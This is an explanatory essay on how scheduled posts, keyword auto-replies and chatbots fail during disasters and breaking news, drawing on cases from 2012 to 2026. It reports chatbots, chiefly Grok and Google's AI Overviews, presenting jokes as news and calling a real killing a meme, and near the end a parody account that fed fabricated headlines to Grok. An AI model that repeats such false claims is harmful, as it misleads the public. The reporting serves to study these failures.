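# How Automated Public Accounts and Chatbots Should Respond to Fast-Moving Events

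## Automated public accounts and unstable context

An automated public-facing agent is software that publishes messages or answers members of the public without a person approving each message. Its deployer is the organization or person it represents. A museum that queues a week of social media posts on Monday is a deployer, and so is an airline with a chatbot on its website. Deployers use these agents because they are cheap and work through the night. But the agents keep running after a disaster, a scandal or a running joke has changed what their messages mean, so they can publish something false or hurtful before anyone notices.

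On 12 June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 bound for London Gatwick crashed moments after take-off from Ahmedabad, killing all but one of the 242 people on board. Less than eight hours later, *The New Yorker*'s Instagram account posted a 2015 cartoon by Joe Dator about the discomforts of air travel. Staff had scheduled the post before the crash, and apparently nobody looked at it again before it went out. Readers protested, the magazine deleted the post after about two hours, and a spokesperson expressed regret for "the inadvertent poor timing", according to press reports gathered in The Daily Cartoonist's *Magazine cartoons*.

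### Four kinds of agent

Scheduled posting is the simplest kind. A person writes and approves a message, then sets a time for software to publish it. Scheduled posting is a borderline case under the definition because a person approved the words. But that approval is based on the circumstances when it was given, and nobody approves the message again when it is published.

Rule-based automatic replies follow instructions such as "if an incoming message contains this word, send that answer". The software matches letters regardless of what the sender meant. If an airline has a rule that answers the word "crash" with steps for restarting its mobile app, someone asking about a relative in a plane crash would receive those steps.

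Chatbots built on language models compose a fresh answer to each question, so no one can approve the wording beforehand. The deployer controls only the instructions, the documents the chatbot may draw on, and any filter on the output. The best-known failures involve chatbots of this kind, including Microsoft's Tay, which users steered into abusive posts in 2016; Air Canada's website chatbot, which misstated the airline's refund rules; and Grok, the chatbot on X, which gave false answers after shootings.

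The newest agents choose and carry out public actions themselves. The deployer sets a goal, and the software selects the steps, which may include whether to post, whom to answer and what to offer. Meta's Business Agent, which runs on WhatsApp and Messenger, has some of this autonomy. It answers questions, recommends products, books appointments and closes sales. An agent that wrongly closes a sale leaves a transaction to undo, in addition to misinforming the customer as a chatbot's wrong answer would.

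Use of the two newer kinds is growing fast, though from different bases. Meta's *Conversations 2026* (2026), which announced the opening of Business Agent to businesses worldwide, reports that more than one million businesses already had one answering customers. *Meta says its business AI now facilitates 10 million conversations a week*, from the marketing trade outlet ContentGrip, puts the traffic of Meta's business tools at ten times its level early in the year. If the one million businesses and 10 million weekly conversations were counted in roughly the same months, the average business has about ten such conversations a week, the volume of a small shop where anyone is unlikely to be watching the chat.

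Larger companies are spending heavily too. When Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 199 customer service leaders in April and May, their spending on AI had risen by 38% while their overall budgets had grown by 2%. But a Gartner (2026) survey of 3,566 customers found that use of companies' own chatbots had not changed measurably since 2022, and that people with a service problem were about three times as likely to turn to an outside AI tool. In a crisis, a company can turn off its own chatbot within minutes, but many of its customers will still get answers about the company from software it does not control.

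People also ask chatbots about the news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of survey respondents worldwide used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and that 35% of those users asked for the latest news. Only 1% of respondents called AI their main source. These are small shares of very large populations, and those who ask for the latest news are the most exposed to outdated answers.

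Agents that act for individuals have also spread quickly. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reported in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in August. That figure does not show how often the agents say anything in public. Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, found that 8.8% of EU businesses with ten or more employees used AI to generate written or spoken language in 2025 (*One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*, The Brussels Times), but that includes text that a person reads and edits before anyone else sees it. None of these figures includes scheduled posts or keyword replies, which need no AI.

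### The path of a message

Something triggers each message from such an agent, and a person or system then composes, checks and publishes it. The message then spreads, and sometimes the deployer corrects it. The *New Yorker* cartoon went through all these stages, in an order that explains the mishap.

The scheduled posts went out at a set time, whether or not a plane had crashed, unless someone remembered the queue and paused it. Other common kinds of agent respond to a keyword or a customer's question, so a news event can set off a burst of messages from them. An agent that chooses when to speak may have no outside trigger.

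The text had been written ten years earlier. A chatbot writes its answer seconds before the user reads it, but the information it draws on may be months old.

The main problem with scheduling posts is that they are checked before the day's news, with no later check unless the deployer adds one. One reader commenting at The Daily Cartoonist, who had worked at a small weekday newspaper, recalled that an editor would proof the pages just before printing and pull any cartoon or advertisement that a fresh tragedy had made insensitive. The pulled cartoon would usually run later. Automatic filters have a related weakness because their rules go out of date. A list of sensitive subjects written last year won't include this morning's crash.

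Even a late check cannot catch a problem created by an event after publication. On the morning of 12 June, the Indian newspaper *Mid-Day* carried a front-page advertisement for KidZania, a children's attraction, showing an Air India aircraft emerging from a building. The Air India crash happened that afternoon.

The last chance to stop a message before it affects any reader is just before publication, when an automated agent usually has no person checking its messages. Once the message is published, people read it at different times and with different knowledge. A post that was harmless at breakfast can reach someone at lunch who has just seen the news.

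An agent or its deployer cannot correct a post until one of them notices the event that made it inappropriate. The delay between the event and that moment is called detection lag, and it occurs even without automation. The Independent reported that the musician Tom Fletcher posted about a flight he was taking on the day of the crash, learned the news from his followers, then deleted the post and apologised. The magazine's staff had very probably heard about the crash well before the cartoon appeared, but they seem to have missed the connection between the crash and their queue of cartoons. A deployer that only follows the headlines can make the same mistake. Deleting the post removed it from the account, but screenshots remained, and newspapers were by then describing it to people who had never seen it.

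### What a chatbot has to go on

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions are good. Its statements about the world come from patterns left by that training rather than from a stored list of facts, and a fluent sentence can be true or false.

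A model's training data end at a date called the knowledge cutoff. A model with a cutoff before 12 June 2025 has no training data about the Air India crash that day. If a user asks about the crash, the model may generate a statement that it has no information, a denial that the crash happened, or a plausible account assembled from earlier crashes.

Retrieval is the usual remedy. The chatbot searches for documents when it receives a question and answers from what it finds. Its information can then be only minutes old, but the answer depends on which documents exist at that moment, which of them the search returns, and how well the model summarizes them.

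Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, gave wrong and inconsistent answers after the crash. NDTV's *How Is Airbus Not Suing Google?* reproduces one user's query, "last airbus fatal crash", which returned that day's disaster in India even though the aircraft was a Boeing. The answer had the right date and country, so retrieval had worked and the error arose in summarizing. The best guess in Ars Technica's *AI Overviews hallucinates that Airbus, not Boeing, involved* (2025) is that many articles about the crash mentioned Airbus as Boeing's main competitor. When Ars Technica's journalists ran similar searches, some answers named Boeing, some named Airbus, and some mixed the two. This variation makes checking hard, because one correct answer in a test is little evidence of what the next user will see. Google removed the faulty response manually.

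The other failure began with false source material, so even a faithful summary would have been false. Posts on social media claimed that a video showed the aircraft that crashed. Google Lens, which searches by image, repeated the claim in its overview of a frame from the video and gave the date, place and destination. Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* established that the footage showed a plane leaving Heathrow in May 2024.

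### When a context is unstable

An unstable context is a period in which the facts, or how the audience will interpret a message, change faster than the agent's information and rules are updated. The same afternoon can therefore be unstable for one agent and stable for another. A queue of posts that someone reviews weekly falls behind during almost any large event. A chatbot that searches the news for every question may have current facts but outdated rules, for instance if its instructions require it to end each answer about flights with a cheerful offer. The instability ends when events slow down or the updates catch up.

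Unstable context takes two forms. In one, the facts are unsettled, such as who the attacker was, how many people died, or whether a video shows what its caption claims. Rumours spread before anyone has established the answers, and an agent that draws on whatever is available will draw on those rumours. Better information resolves this problem once it exists.

In the other form, the facts are settled but the audience's mood or the meaning of a word has changed. A cheerful advertisement is as accurate after a massacre as it was before. Dator's cartoon contained no false statement in 2015 or in 2025. Audiences also disagree about what is appropriate, so an agent has no agreed answer to look up. Several commenters at The Daily Cartoonist thought the magazine had nothing to apologise for. One pointed out that the cartoon mentioned neither safety nor India, and that roughly 100,000 commercial flights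 take off and land every day. Another objected that any aeroplane joke now seemed forbidden for an unknown number of days after a disaster. This objection is fair. The protests show that many readers took the cartoon badly, which gave the magazine a reason to remove it, but they do not show how many subjects had become unsuitable or for how long.

A major event usually brings both forms at once, and they need different treatment. Waiting for confirmation would have helped with the mislabelled video but not with the cartoon, which was jarring because of the confirmed news.

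An error is ordinary, rather than caused by unstable context, if the agent would have made it even with fully current information and rules. By that standard the Airbus answer was an ordinary error, because press reports that day had already identified the aircraft correctly and the system garbled them. Air Canada's error was also ordinary, because it concerned a standing policy. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because pausing an agent during a crisis does not fix a fault that it also has in quiet weeks. An event can still make an ordinary error far more harmful, because many more people ask the question that triggers it.

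### Hold, delay and escalation

A deployer that expects trouble can do three things short of switching the agent off permanently. A hold stops a class of messages until a stated condition, called the release condition, is met. A delay postpones a particular message for a limited time so that better information can arrive. Escalation passes a decision to a person with the authority to make it.

Google uses something close to a hold. The Reuters Institute found that the company disables AI Overviews for certain news queries, especially about breaking or developing stories, and shows links to original reporting instead. In the United Kingdom, searches for the latest news of the Iran war returned no overview, but searches for background on the war returned one. Anyone who sets up a hold therefore has to decide which messages it covers, and it can miss messages near the boundary. "Last airbus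 fatal crash" reads like a question about aviation history, so a rule aimed at breaking news might well have missed it.

The small newspaper that pulled a cartoon and ran it later was using a delay. A delay needs a time limit, whereas a hold needs a condition for ending it. Delays suit messages that lose little by waiting, such as a cartoon that can run a week later. For a passenger who asks whether tonight's flight will leave, a long delay amounts to a refusal to answer.

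Escalation differs from both because it hands the decision to a person, who may publish the message, rewrite it or drop it. Meta's product lets each business choose when a member of staff steps in, and 87% of customers told Gartner (2026) that companies using generative AI in customer service must provide access to a human agent. But someone with the power to decide has to be on duty. If a chatbot escalates a question at three in the morning and nobody answers until nine, the deployer must already have decided whether the chatbot stays silent or replies in the meantime.

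## Posts scheduled before an event and published after it

Someone who approves a scheduled post has to guess how it will read when it goes out. The guess is usually safe, because most days are much like the day before. It fails when news breaks after the post is approved and changes how people read it.

Jenn's Trends (2013), a social media marketing blog, observed nine days after the Boston Marathon bombing that ordinary users don't understand scheduling and imagine someone at a computer typing each message. To these users, a cheerful post during a tragedy seems to come from a person who has heard the news and doesn't care, so even a post on an unrelated subject can offend.

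### Accidents with queues, 2012 to 2025

At 9:20 a.m. Eastern time on 20 July 2012, the Twitter account of *American Rifleman*, a journal of the National Rifle Association (NRA), posted "Good morning, shooters. Happy Friday! Weekend plans?" A few hours earlier, a gunman had killed 12 people at a midnight film screening in Aurora, Colorado. Regular readers would have taken "shooters" to mean people who shoot for sport, but that morning the word also described the gunman. The tweet stayed up for more than two hours, according to HuffPost (2012), and the account later disappeared. The Los Angeles Times' *Colorado shooting* (2012) quoted an NRA statement offering condolences.

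It is uncertain whether anyone had scheduled the tweet. HuffPost thought it possible because the tweet went out at 9:20 through HootSuite, a program for managing social media accounts that schedules posts at five-minute intervals. But one in five posts typed by hand would also fall on a five-minute mark. An NRA spokesman told CNN that "a single individual, unaware of events in Colorado" had tweeted it, which sounds more like someone typing before looking at the news. If so, pausing a queue of scheduled posts would not have stopped the tweet.

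Automation was more clearly the cause when *Top Gear*, the BBC's motoring programme, tweeted during Britain's two-minute silence for its war dead. Carscoops reported that at 11:01 a.m. on Remembrance Sunday, 11 November 2012, the programme's account promoted the week's most-watched video, about a race between a Bentley and a train. Its presenter Jeremy Clarkson called the tweet "astonishingly stupid", and *Top Gear* apologised for "the automated tweet". Channel 4 News (2012) listed other accounts that had posted during the silence, including one of Channel 4's own, which also blamed automation, and that of the holiday company Butlins, which apologised for its timing. The Independent's *Armistice Day* reported that the UK Parliament's account published a scheduled tweet about an investigation into historic child abuse at 11:01 a.m. on 11 November 2014, again during the silence.

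The date and time of the silence are public long in advance, so a deployer can block out those minutes when it fills the queue, without having to detect anything. It has to do so deliberately, because people often schedule posts for round hours such as 11 a.m.

Publishers could not have known to pause their scheduled posts before the Boston Marathon bombing of 15 April 2013. Jeremy Stahl, who ran the Twitter account of the online magazine *Slate*, said in NPR's *Separating Social Media's Fact From Fiction Amid Crisis* (2013) that he saw the news 10 or 15 minutes after it broke and first shut off the automated feed. He was slightly too late to stop a tweet linking to the advice column Dear Prudence, which went out during the first reports. His article for Slate (2013) put turning off automated feeds first in its advice to other media outlets. David Armano of the public relations firm Edelman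 tweeted the same instruction to brands that day, according to PR Daily's *When should a company suspend its social media activity?*

Some people forgot they had posts queued. Holtz, a communications consultant, admitted in *The conundrum of being a non-U.S. company* that he had done this himself. He had set up promotions for his podcast in GaggleAmp, a service that passes messages to volunteers who share them from their own accounts, and remembered them only when a listener in Australia shared one. Pausing his own accounts would not have stopped these messages, because they went out from other people's accounts.

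A scheduled post can also become false. In June 2012, a stage collapse in Toronto killed one person and forced the cancellation of a Radiohead concert, but a scheduled tweet from the promoter, Live Nation, still advertised the show. NewsWhip's *When Reactive Marketing Goes Rogue* (2013) showed the tweet beside the company's live update about the accident. Anyone who saw only the scheduled tweet could have set out for the venue. A more common problem is tone. On 16 September 2013, the day of a mass shooting in Washington and during catastrophic floods in Colorado, the food-ordering site Seamless tweeted a National Guacamole Day joke that "nothing else matters". The company said it had scheduled the tweet far in advance, according to Consumerist's *Scheduling Promotional Tweets Ahead Is Convenient*. It deleted the tweet and apologised to some of the people who complained.

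The same accident still happens. On 12 June 2025, the day of the Air India crash and the *New Yorker* cartoon, the British television personality Mark Wright's Instagram account showed his family in front of a private jet. The caption said that for now they would "take row 26 with no extra leg room". According to The Independent's *Mark Wright apologises for ‘inappropriate’ post after Air India plane crash* (2025), Wright said he had scheduled a series of holiday posts the week before and deleted this one as soon as he logged in and saw it. LADbible's *Mark Wright apologises for 'horrendously coincidental' social media post* reports his case alongside that of Tom Fletcher, a musician who posted about his own flight that day before he had heard the news. The two posts looked very similar to followers, but clearing the queue of scheduled posts could have prevented only Wright's.

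### KFC Germany and the calendar of observances

On 9 November 2022, KFC's app in Germany sent users a push notification that announced the memorial day for Kristallnacht and continued, in translation, "Treat yourself with more tender Cheese on your crispy Chicken." Kristallnacht was the wave of Nazi attacks on 9 and 10 November 1938 that killed more than 90 people and destroyed Jewish businesses and places of worship. Many regard it as the beginning of the Holocaust. About an hour later, the company sent a second notification apologising for "an error in our system". Snopes (2022) reproduced the German text of the first message and the apology. Screenshots of both messages circulated on Twitter, though KFC Germany did not confirm the wording of the first, as CNN's *KFC Germany apologizes for advertising a Kristallnacht promotion* noted.

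KFC blamed a "semi-automated content creation process linked to calendars that include national observances". According to Taylor (2022), in *KFC blames bot for chicken promotion*, the system reportedly picked out notable days and wrote a promotion for each, which a person was supposed to check. KFC said that staff had not properly followed the review process, so an unapproved message went out. It suspended all app messages while it examined the failure.

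This failure differs from the others because nothing changed between the writing of the message and its publication. The pogrom had happened 84 years earlier, and the software had the correct date. But it apparently could not distinguish days of celebration from days of mourning, so it treated 9 November as an occasion for promotion. The text of the notification showed which kind of day it was. *Gedenktag* is German for a day of remembrance, and *Reichspogromnacht*, the name used for the event, contains the word "pogrom", so anyone who read German and looked at the first line would have stopped the message.

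KFC's message was therefore an ordinary error, not one caused by changing events. The same calendar would have produced the same kind of message in any year, and monitoring breaking news would not have caught it. A better remedy is to let the software write promotions only for dates that a person has marked as suitable, so that overlooking a date means one missed advertisement. When the software may use any date that nobody has excluded, an oversight can lead to a promotion tied to the anniversary of a pogrom. KFC also had a review step, which the system evidently allowed a message to bypass. Blocking every message that lacks a recorded approval would close that gap, although a hurried reviewer can still approve a message without reading it.

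### Posts that people wrote after the event

Other notorious posts were written after the event. On 16 April 2013, the day after the Boston bombing, the recipe website Epicurious told the city "our hearts are with you" and offered "a bowl of breakfast energy". Half an hour later it suggested whole-grain cranberry scones "in honor of Boston and New England", according to CBS News' *Epicurious apologizes for "insensitive" Boston tweet*. Both tweets refer to the attack, so whoever wrote them knew about it. They may have been scheduled, but deleting everything queued before the bombing would not have stopped them.

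Epicurious made matters worse with its apology, a stream of identical tweets saying that its posts "seemed" insensitive. Throughline Group's *Can Ignoring A Social Media Disaster Make It Go Away?* (2013) says this appeared to blame readers for being touchy. That afternoon Epicurious conceded that the original posts "were, frankly, insensitive", and then said nothing more for six days.

At 2:17 p.m. on 21 April 2016, soon after news broke that the musician Prince had died, the account of the breakfast cereal Cheerios posted "Rest in peace" on a purple background, with a Cheerio as the dot on the "i". Many fans took it for an advertisement. *Cheerios Angers Fans With Tweet About Prince's Death* (Wahba, 2016) quotes the company's explanation that it had wanted to acknowledge a musician from its home state of Minnesota, and had removed the tweet so that nobody would misinterpret it. More up-to-date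 information would not have helped, because whoever wrote the post already knew that Prince had died but misjudged how grieving fans would react to cereal branding.

The online clothes shop Celeb Boutique is a harder case. On the day of the Aurora shooting, it noticed that "#Aurora" was trending on Twitter and announced that this was "clearly about our Kim K inspired #Aurora dress". Maclean's reported the shop's later explanation that it was not based in the United States and had not checked why the word was trending. Like Fletcher, the person who wrote the post did not know about the massacre. But Fletcher had no particular reason to check the news before mentioning his flight, whereas the shop was responding to a sudden surge of interest in a word and guessed at the cause. That was a failure of judgement too, and a single search would have prevented it.

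A queue can also keep running because its owner sees no reason to stop it, and a stop control doesn't help in that case. Guy Kawasaki, a marketing author with more than 1.2 million followers, kept tweeting as usual through the Boston bombing. Six Pixels' *The Perfect Tweet* reports that when people objected, he mocked them for having fewer than 1,500 followers. Accounts differ on whether software or interns were sending the tweets, but either way, Kawasaki knew about both the bombing and the complaints by the time he responded.

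Pausing a queue works when the deployer would have withdrawn the post on learning the news. Stahl and Wright clearly would have, and judging by their apologies, so would most of the others whose scheduled posts went out at the wrong time. A pause would not have stopped the Epicurious and Cheerios posts, because the people behind them had heard the news and published because of it. A one-day ban on all promotion might have stopped them, but only if they had recognised a recipe attached to a condolence as promotion.

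### How many posts get out before the queue stops

Suppose a company runs 40 accounts, one for each of its branches, and each account publishes a scheduled post every two hours. Together they send 20 posts an hour. If the staff take 45 minutes to notice a disaster and another 30 to stop the queue, it runs for 75 minutes, or 1.25 hours, after the event. In that time 20 × 1.25 = 25 posts go out. The general formula is

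posts sent = (number of accounts ÷ hours between posts) × (detection lag + stopping time),

with both times in hours.

The company is invented, but the times are realistic. Stahl, whose job was to watch the feed, needed 10 to 15 minutes to learn of the Boston bombing. The public relations agency InkHouse told its clients that afternoon to shut off their scheduled tweets, and some were shocked that it took almost 20 minutes (*How to behave on social media in the wake of a tragedy*, 2013). With a lag of 15 minutes and a stopping time of 20, the 40 accounts would still send about 12 posts. If the disaster happened at night and nobody looked for eight hours, they would send 160 before anyone started to stop them.

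Each minute saved in detection or stopping prevents about a third of a post. Stopping time is usually easier to shorten because it depends on the deployer's own tools. A single control that halts all 40 accounts within a minute would reduce the total from 25 posts to about 15. Without one, staff have to log in to each account in turn. Posting slows as they work, so about five posts rather than ten go out during that half hour, for a total of 20. Only faster detection can reduce the 15 posts sent before anyone notices.

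The average can mislead if the posts are not evenly spread. Suppose all 40 accounts publish at the same moment, every two hours on the hour. In a 75-minute period, either all 40 posts go out or none do. The chance that they go out is 75 in 120, or five in eight, so the average is still 25, but no single event would produce that number. Staggering the posts makes it almost certain that a few will go out, but it also gives the staff a chance to act on the first complaint. A single account posting every two hours has the same five-in-eight chance of sending one post before it stops, and one post was enough to embarrass *The New Yorker*.

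### Whether to give up scheduling

After the mass shooting at a school in Newtown, Connecticut, in December 2012, some public relations professionals concluded that companies should stop automating tweets altogether. One of them, the Ontario firm Mach One Communications, argued that the point of Twitter was to engage in real time, which nobody can do while asleep. Throughline Group's *Should You Cancel Your Pre-Scheduled Tweets Forever?* gave the argument some force by describing automated tweets from media trainers, who teach people how to speak in public, that were still appearing five and six hours after the shooting. One tweet offered help with any spokesperson who had "trouble staying on message".

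The media trainer who wrote that article nevertheless defended scheduling. He would queue a few tweets before a day out with his wife, keep his phone on for news alerts, and delete the tweets if something terrible happened. If he expected to be out of reach for more than an hour or so, such as on a flight without Wi-Fi, he would schedule nothing. A reader who managed an agency's account among many other duties said scheduling kept the agency visible. The reader also checked the feed throughout the day.

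Without scheduling, someone decides to publish each post at the time it goes out, but that person may not have seen the news, as happened with Fletcher and Celeb Boutique. Posting by hand is hardest for small organizations where nobody can watch the account all day. For an account that posts once a week, it takes so little effort that the owner might as well do it.

A watched queue is better for busier accounts, but someone has to compare it with the news, which the staff of *The New Yorker* apparently did not do on the day of the Air India crash. That person also has to be able to stop posts from wherever they are. One reader of the Throughline article advised against any scheduler that does not let users delete posts from a phone, having found HootSuite's Android app unreliable for this. The stop control also has to cover every queue, including the kind that Holtz forgot.

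The person watching must also see the event as a reason to stop scheduled posts. On 14 April 2013, the day before the Boston bombing, militants killed 35 people in an attack on Somalia's Supreme Court in Mogadishu, and according to Holtz, not one American company suspended its marketing. Someone watching from Boston may never hear of such an attack, but followers in Mogadishu will. A company with readers in many countries therefore needs rules for stopping posts that do not depend on what one employee finds shocking.

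It is hard to say how often watching succeeds, because the press reports queues that published posts at a bad time and has no reason to report those that someone cleared in time. The one-hour limit is a sensible compromise, but an account that posts every two hours still has a 50% chance of publishing during an hour when nobody can stop it.

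## Keyword triggers, irony and satire

Unlike a scheduled post, an automatic reply responds to what someone has said. It can therefore go wrong even when no major event is happening, if the software reacts to the wording and misses what the person meant. The simplest systems look for a single word. Language models process whole conversations, but they can still mistake a joke for a serious report, or the reverse.

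### Reactions set off by a word

In February 2013, Twitter user Mark Murphy attacked American Airlines over its merger with US Airways and called it, with an expletive, the largest and worst airline in the world. The airline's account thanked him for his support. It then backtracked, and both replies soon disappeared, according to Stampler's *American Airlines Will Respond To Every Tweet*.

Stampler took the thank-you for a "robo-tweet", and a rule that thanked anyone who mentioned the merger would have produced it. But PR Daily's *American Airlines responds to every tweet with original, non-scripted answers* reports that the airline's staff told a trade publication their replies were never scripted. An employee skimming tweets about the merger could have made the same mistake.

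Stampler's other example looks more mechanical. A man had accused the insurer Progressive of defending his sister's killer in court to avoid paying out, and his post spread widely. Progressive's account sent the same message to one angry person after another, beside the smiling face of Flo, its advertising character. Either software or an employee may have pasted the text, but in both cases nobody adapted it to the people who received it.

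In August 2018, Facebook's software automatically showed balloons and confetti on posts about an earthquake on the Indonesian island of Lombok. The earthquake had killed at least 347 people, according to Reuters' *Facebook apologises for decorating Lombok earthquake posts with balloons, confetti* (2018). Indonesians wrote that they hoped others would be *selamat*, which can mean "safe" but also appears in congratulations, and the software treated it as a congratulation. Facebook apologised and turned the feature off locally, as Bach (2018) reported in *Facebook Apologizes for Algorithm Mishap That Threw Balloons and Confetti*.

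Herman Saksono, an Indonesian doctoral student in human-computer interaction, was surprised that Facebook had not allowed for the double meaning. A test before the earthquake might have found the problem but made it look minor. Suppose, hypothetically, that on an ordinary day 95 of every 100 posts containing the word are congratulations and five are wishes for someone's safety. The animation misfires 5% of the time. If wishes for safety become 100 times as common after an earthquake, while congratulations stay the same, the animation misfires in 500 of every 595 posts, or 84%. Any rule that relies on a word's usual meaning can fail this way when news changes how people use the word.

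The confetti animation also appeared on other people's messages, so a frightened person's post looked like a celebration. Excluding every trigger word with a second, serious meaning would have prevented this with almost no downside, since leaving out the confetti harms nobody.

The trigger can be a type of page rather than a word. In October 2023, Microsoft's news aggregator carried a Guardian article about a woman found dead at a school in Australia. Microsoft's software placed an AI-generated poll beside the article, inviting readers to vote on how she had died. Asking readers what they think caused an event is ordinary under an article about a football team's defeat, but the software apparently had no rule against asking this about a death.

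Readers blamed the Guardian and the article's author, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches probe after AI poll on woman's death sparks blowback* (2023). The Guardian's chief executive, Anna Bateson, asked Microsoft to add a note taking full responsibility. Microsoft switched off its automatic polls on all news articles while it investigated. This also stopped harmless polls, but probably few readers minded.

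### Irony, sarcasm, satire and parody

Irony conveys an attitude that differs from the one the speaker seems to express. Sarcasm is irony with a target, usually a person or a company. *Sarc7* (2025), which introduced a set of tests for language models, defines sarcasm as remarks that convey the opposite of their literal meaning, and adds that the meaning also depends on the speaker's intent, tone and shared context. Satire ridicules real people, organizations or events, often through irony and exaggeration. Parody imitates the style of a person, publication or genre for comic effect. *The Onion*, an American website of invented news stories, does both by imitating newspapers to ridicule the people in the news.

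Defining sarcasm as "the opposite of the literal meaning" is a useful start, but it misses some cases. A passenger stranded overnight might tweet, "I do love an airline that keeps its passengers informed." She does love such airlines, so the sentence is literally true, but she is sarcastically suggesting that this airline isn't one of them.

Two accounts from linguistics and psychology explain this example better. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson proposed in 1981 that an ironic speaker echoes a thought that others hold or might hold, while showing scorn for it. The passenger is echoing the airline's promises. This also explains why ironic praise is more common than ironic blame. People generally hope for good things, so after a failure there is nearly always a hope to echo. "What a terrible flight" is odd after a perfect flight, unless somebody had predicted a terrible one.

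Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig argued in 1984 that an ironic speaker pretends to be a naive person who means the words sincerely, and expects the real audience to see through the act. This fits satire well, because a satirist often keeps up the act for a whole article. The literary critic Wayne Booth had earlier described a similar device in fiction, the unreliable narrator, whose account the reader learns not to trust because the author evidently sees things differently.

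The two accounts disagree about what the speaker is doing, and Wilson was still arguing against the pretence theorists in 2006. But on both accounts, the decisive evidence of irony is often missing from the sentence. A reader who has never seen the airline's promises may miss the echo, and one who doesn't know the speaker may miss the pretence.

A Chinese sarcasm detector that used each person's past behaviour as well as the text and its context did better than models without that history (*A GAN and LLM-Driven Data Augmentation Framework for Dynamic Linguistic Pattern Modeling*, 2026). The systems differed in other ways too, so the history may not account for the whole gain. In Nigeria, switching from Standard English to Pidgin can itself signal sarcasm (*The Register Gap*, 2026). A system tested only on American English might ignore a switch that a listener from Lagos would notice.

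Telling satire from misinformation is harder still. Both often use emotional language, villains and claims nobody can check, and *FakeSpotter* (2026) concludes that no classifier can reliably tell them apart by their wording without evidence of the author's intent.

People also have trouble recognising satire. Poe's law, an internet adage rather than an established scientific law, is named after Nathan Poe. In a 2005 online argument about creationism, he wrote that without a smiley or another obvious sign of humour, somebody will always mistake a parody of an extreme view for the real thing. Sincere statements of extreme views are also often mistaken for parody. A clear label helps in both cases, as long as it stays attached when other people copy the text.

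### Jokes published as fact

On 16 April 2024, the basketball player Klay Thompson missed all ten of his shots as the Golden State Warriors lost to the Sacramento Kings. In basketball slang, a "brick" is a bad miss. Fans began copying and pasting a mock statement by a homeowner who told the police that Thompson had vandalized their house with bricks. Know Your Meme's *Twitter's AI-powered 'Trending' Tab Thinks Warriors Player Klay Thompson Went On Literal* (2024) reproduces the text, which begins "First off… I am ok." This was clearly pretence, since nobody who posted it expected to be believed.

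At the time, X was using Grok to write headlines and one-paragraph summaries from the latest posts, as Quartz explained. Grok's story that Thompson was vandalizing houses in Sacramento reached fifth place on X's list of trending news. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot turns viral X jokes into fake news* (2024) listed broken windows, an investigation, no comment yet from Thompson, and no injuries as details Grok had apparently made up. But the window and the police were already in the fans' joke. The line about Thompson not having commented, which is standard in crime reports, looks like Grok's own addition.

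Know Your Meme suggests that the story arose because so many people posted the joke. A system that summarizes popular posts can treat a large number of them as confirmation. Near-identical wording should have lowered the system's confidence, because copies of one text come from a single source, whereas witnesses to a crime would describe it in their own words. Such wording doesn't prove that the posts are a joke, since people also copy genuine appeals for help word for word.

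Many users pointed out the mistake, but the story was still up when Know Your Meme published its article the next day. X displayed a warning that Grok "can make mistakes", but this gave Thompson little protection. The Decoder collected similar errors from the same month. Grok turned jokes about a solar eclipse into a report that the sun's behaviour had surprised experts. It also reported as news a joke about New York's mayor sending police into the subway to shoot an earthquake.

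In these cases the joke was hours old, but Google's AI Overviews drew on much older ones. When Google opened the feature to everyone in the United States in May 2024, users found that it answered the question "How many rocks should I eat?" with material from a satirical article. Google (2024) explained that almost nobody had asked the question before or written about it seriously. The main source on the topic was the satirical article, which a geological software company had republished on its website. According to GeekWire, the article came from *The Onion*, where readers expect satire. Republishing it on a geology company's website removed that clue.

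Google built AI Overviews to show only information backed by top search results. That protects against made-up claims, but it also led the system to repeat a joke about using glue to make cheese stick to pizza. The joke came from a discussion forum, where sarcastic posts appear beside sincere ones. GeekWire reported that a satirical story from the Seattle website The Needling also appeared in AI Overviews for a few days. Its headline said that Mount Rainier would not erupt in the reader's lifetime, "with Possible Exception of Very End".

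Google responded by limiting satire, humour and user-written material in the overviews and by improving its detection of nonsensical questions. Limiting these sources helps because a summary can't repeat a joke that the system never retrieves, but it also excludes some good first-hand advice from forums. Meanwhile, users were sharing faked screenshots of overviews, including some with dangerous advice about smoking in pregnancy. Google said those answers had never appeared, so some of the people mocking the overviews had probably believed fakes.

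### A real killing described as a joke

On 10 September 2025, a gunman killed the American political activist Charlie Kirk during an event at Utah Valley University. Authentic video of the shooting spread on X, and users asked Grok about it. Grok replied that the video was "a meme edit" with effects added for comedy, and that Kirk was "fine and active as ever", according to The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination*.

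Futurism reported that when a user asked whether Kirk could have survived, Grok answered that he "takes the roast in stride with a laugh". When another user objected that Kirk had been shot through the neck, Grok repeated that it was a meme video. It later acknowledged the death, but by the next morning it was again replying that Kirk was alive and that the reports were probably a meme. Its posts claiming he had survived were still online when Futurism published its article. Grok and other chatbots also made factual errors about the killing that were unrelated to humour.

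The most likely explanation is that Grok treated the video like most clips of its kind. Kirk was known for debating students, and people often edit debate videos into jokes. The model's training data predated his death. An extraordinary event with little reporting looks much like a hoax, and Grok apparently defaulted to the more familiar explanation. It could repeat the error after being corrected because a correction in one conversation does not change the underlying model. The next user's question starts the process again, with whatever posts the search returns.

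The user's objection should have mattered more. Someone who describes a wound in the neck and swears at a cheerful answer probably doesn't think the video is a joke. They may be wrong about it, but the tone of the reply should change at once, even before anyone has settled the facts.

### Invented headlines addressed to Grok

In September 2026, an X account called @RabbiJeffx posted what looked like screenshots of *New York Post* headlines and asked Grok about them, often with "@grok yes/no". The newspaper had published none of the headlines that the fact-checking organization Lead Stories investigated. The account was labeled as parody and satire, and its profile described the rabbi and everything he posted as fictional. Lead Stories' *Fake New York Post Headlines From Parody Rabbi Account* (2026) found that only some of the screenshots had the account's watermark, so anyone who saw one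 of the others elsewhere had no warning that it came from a parody account.

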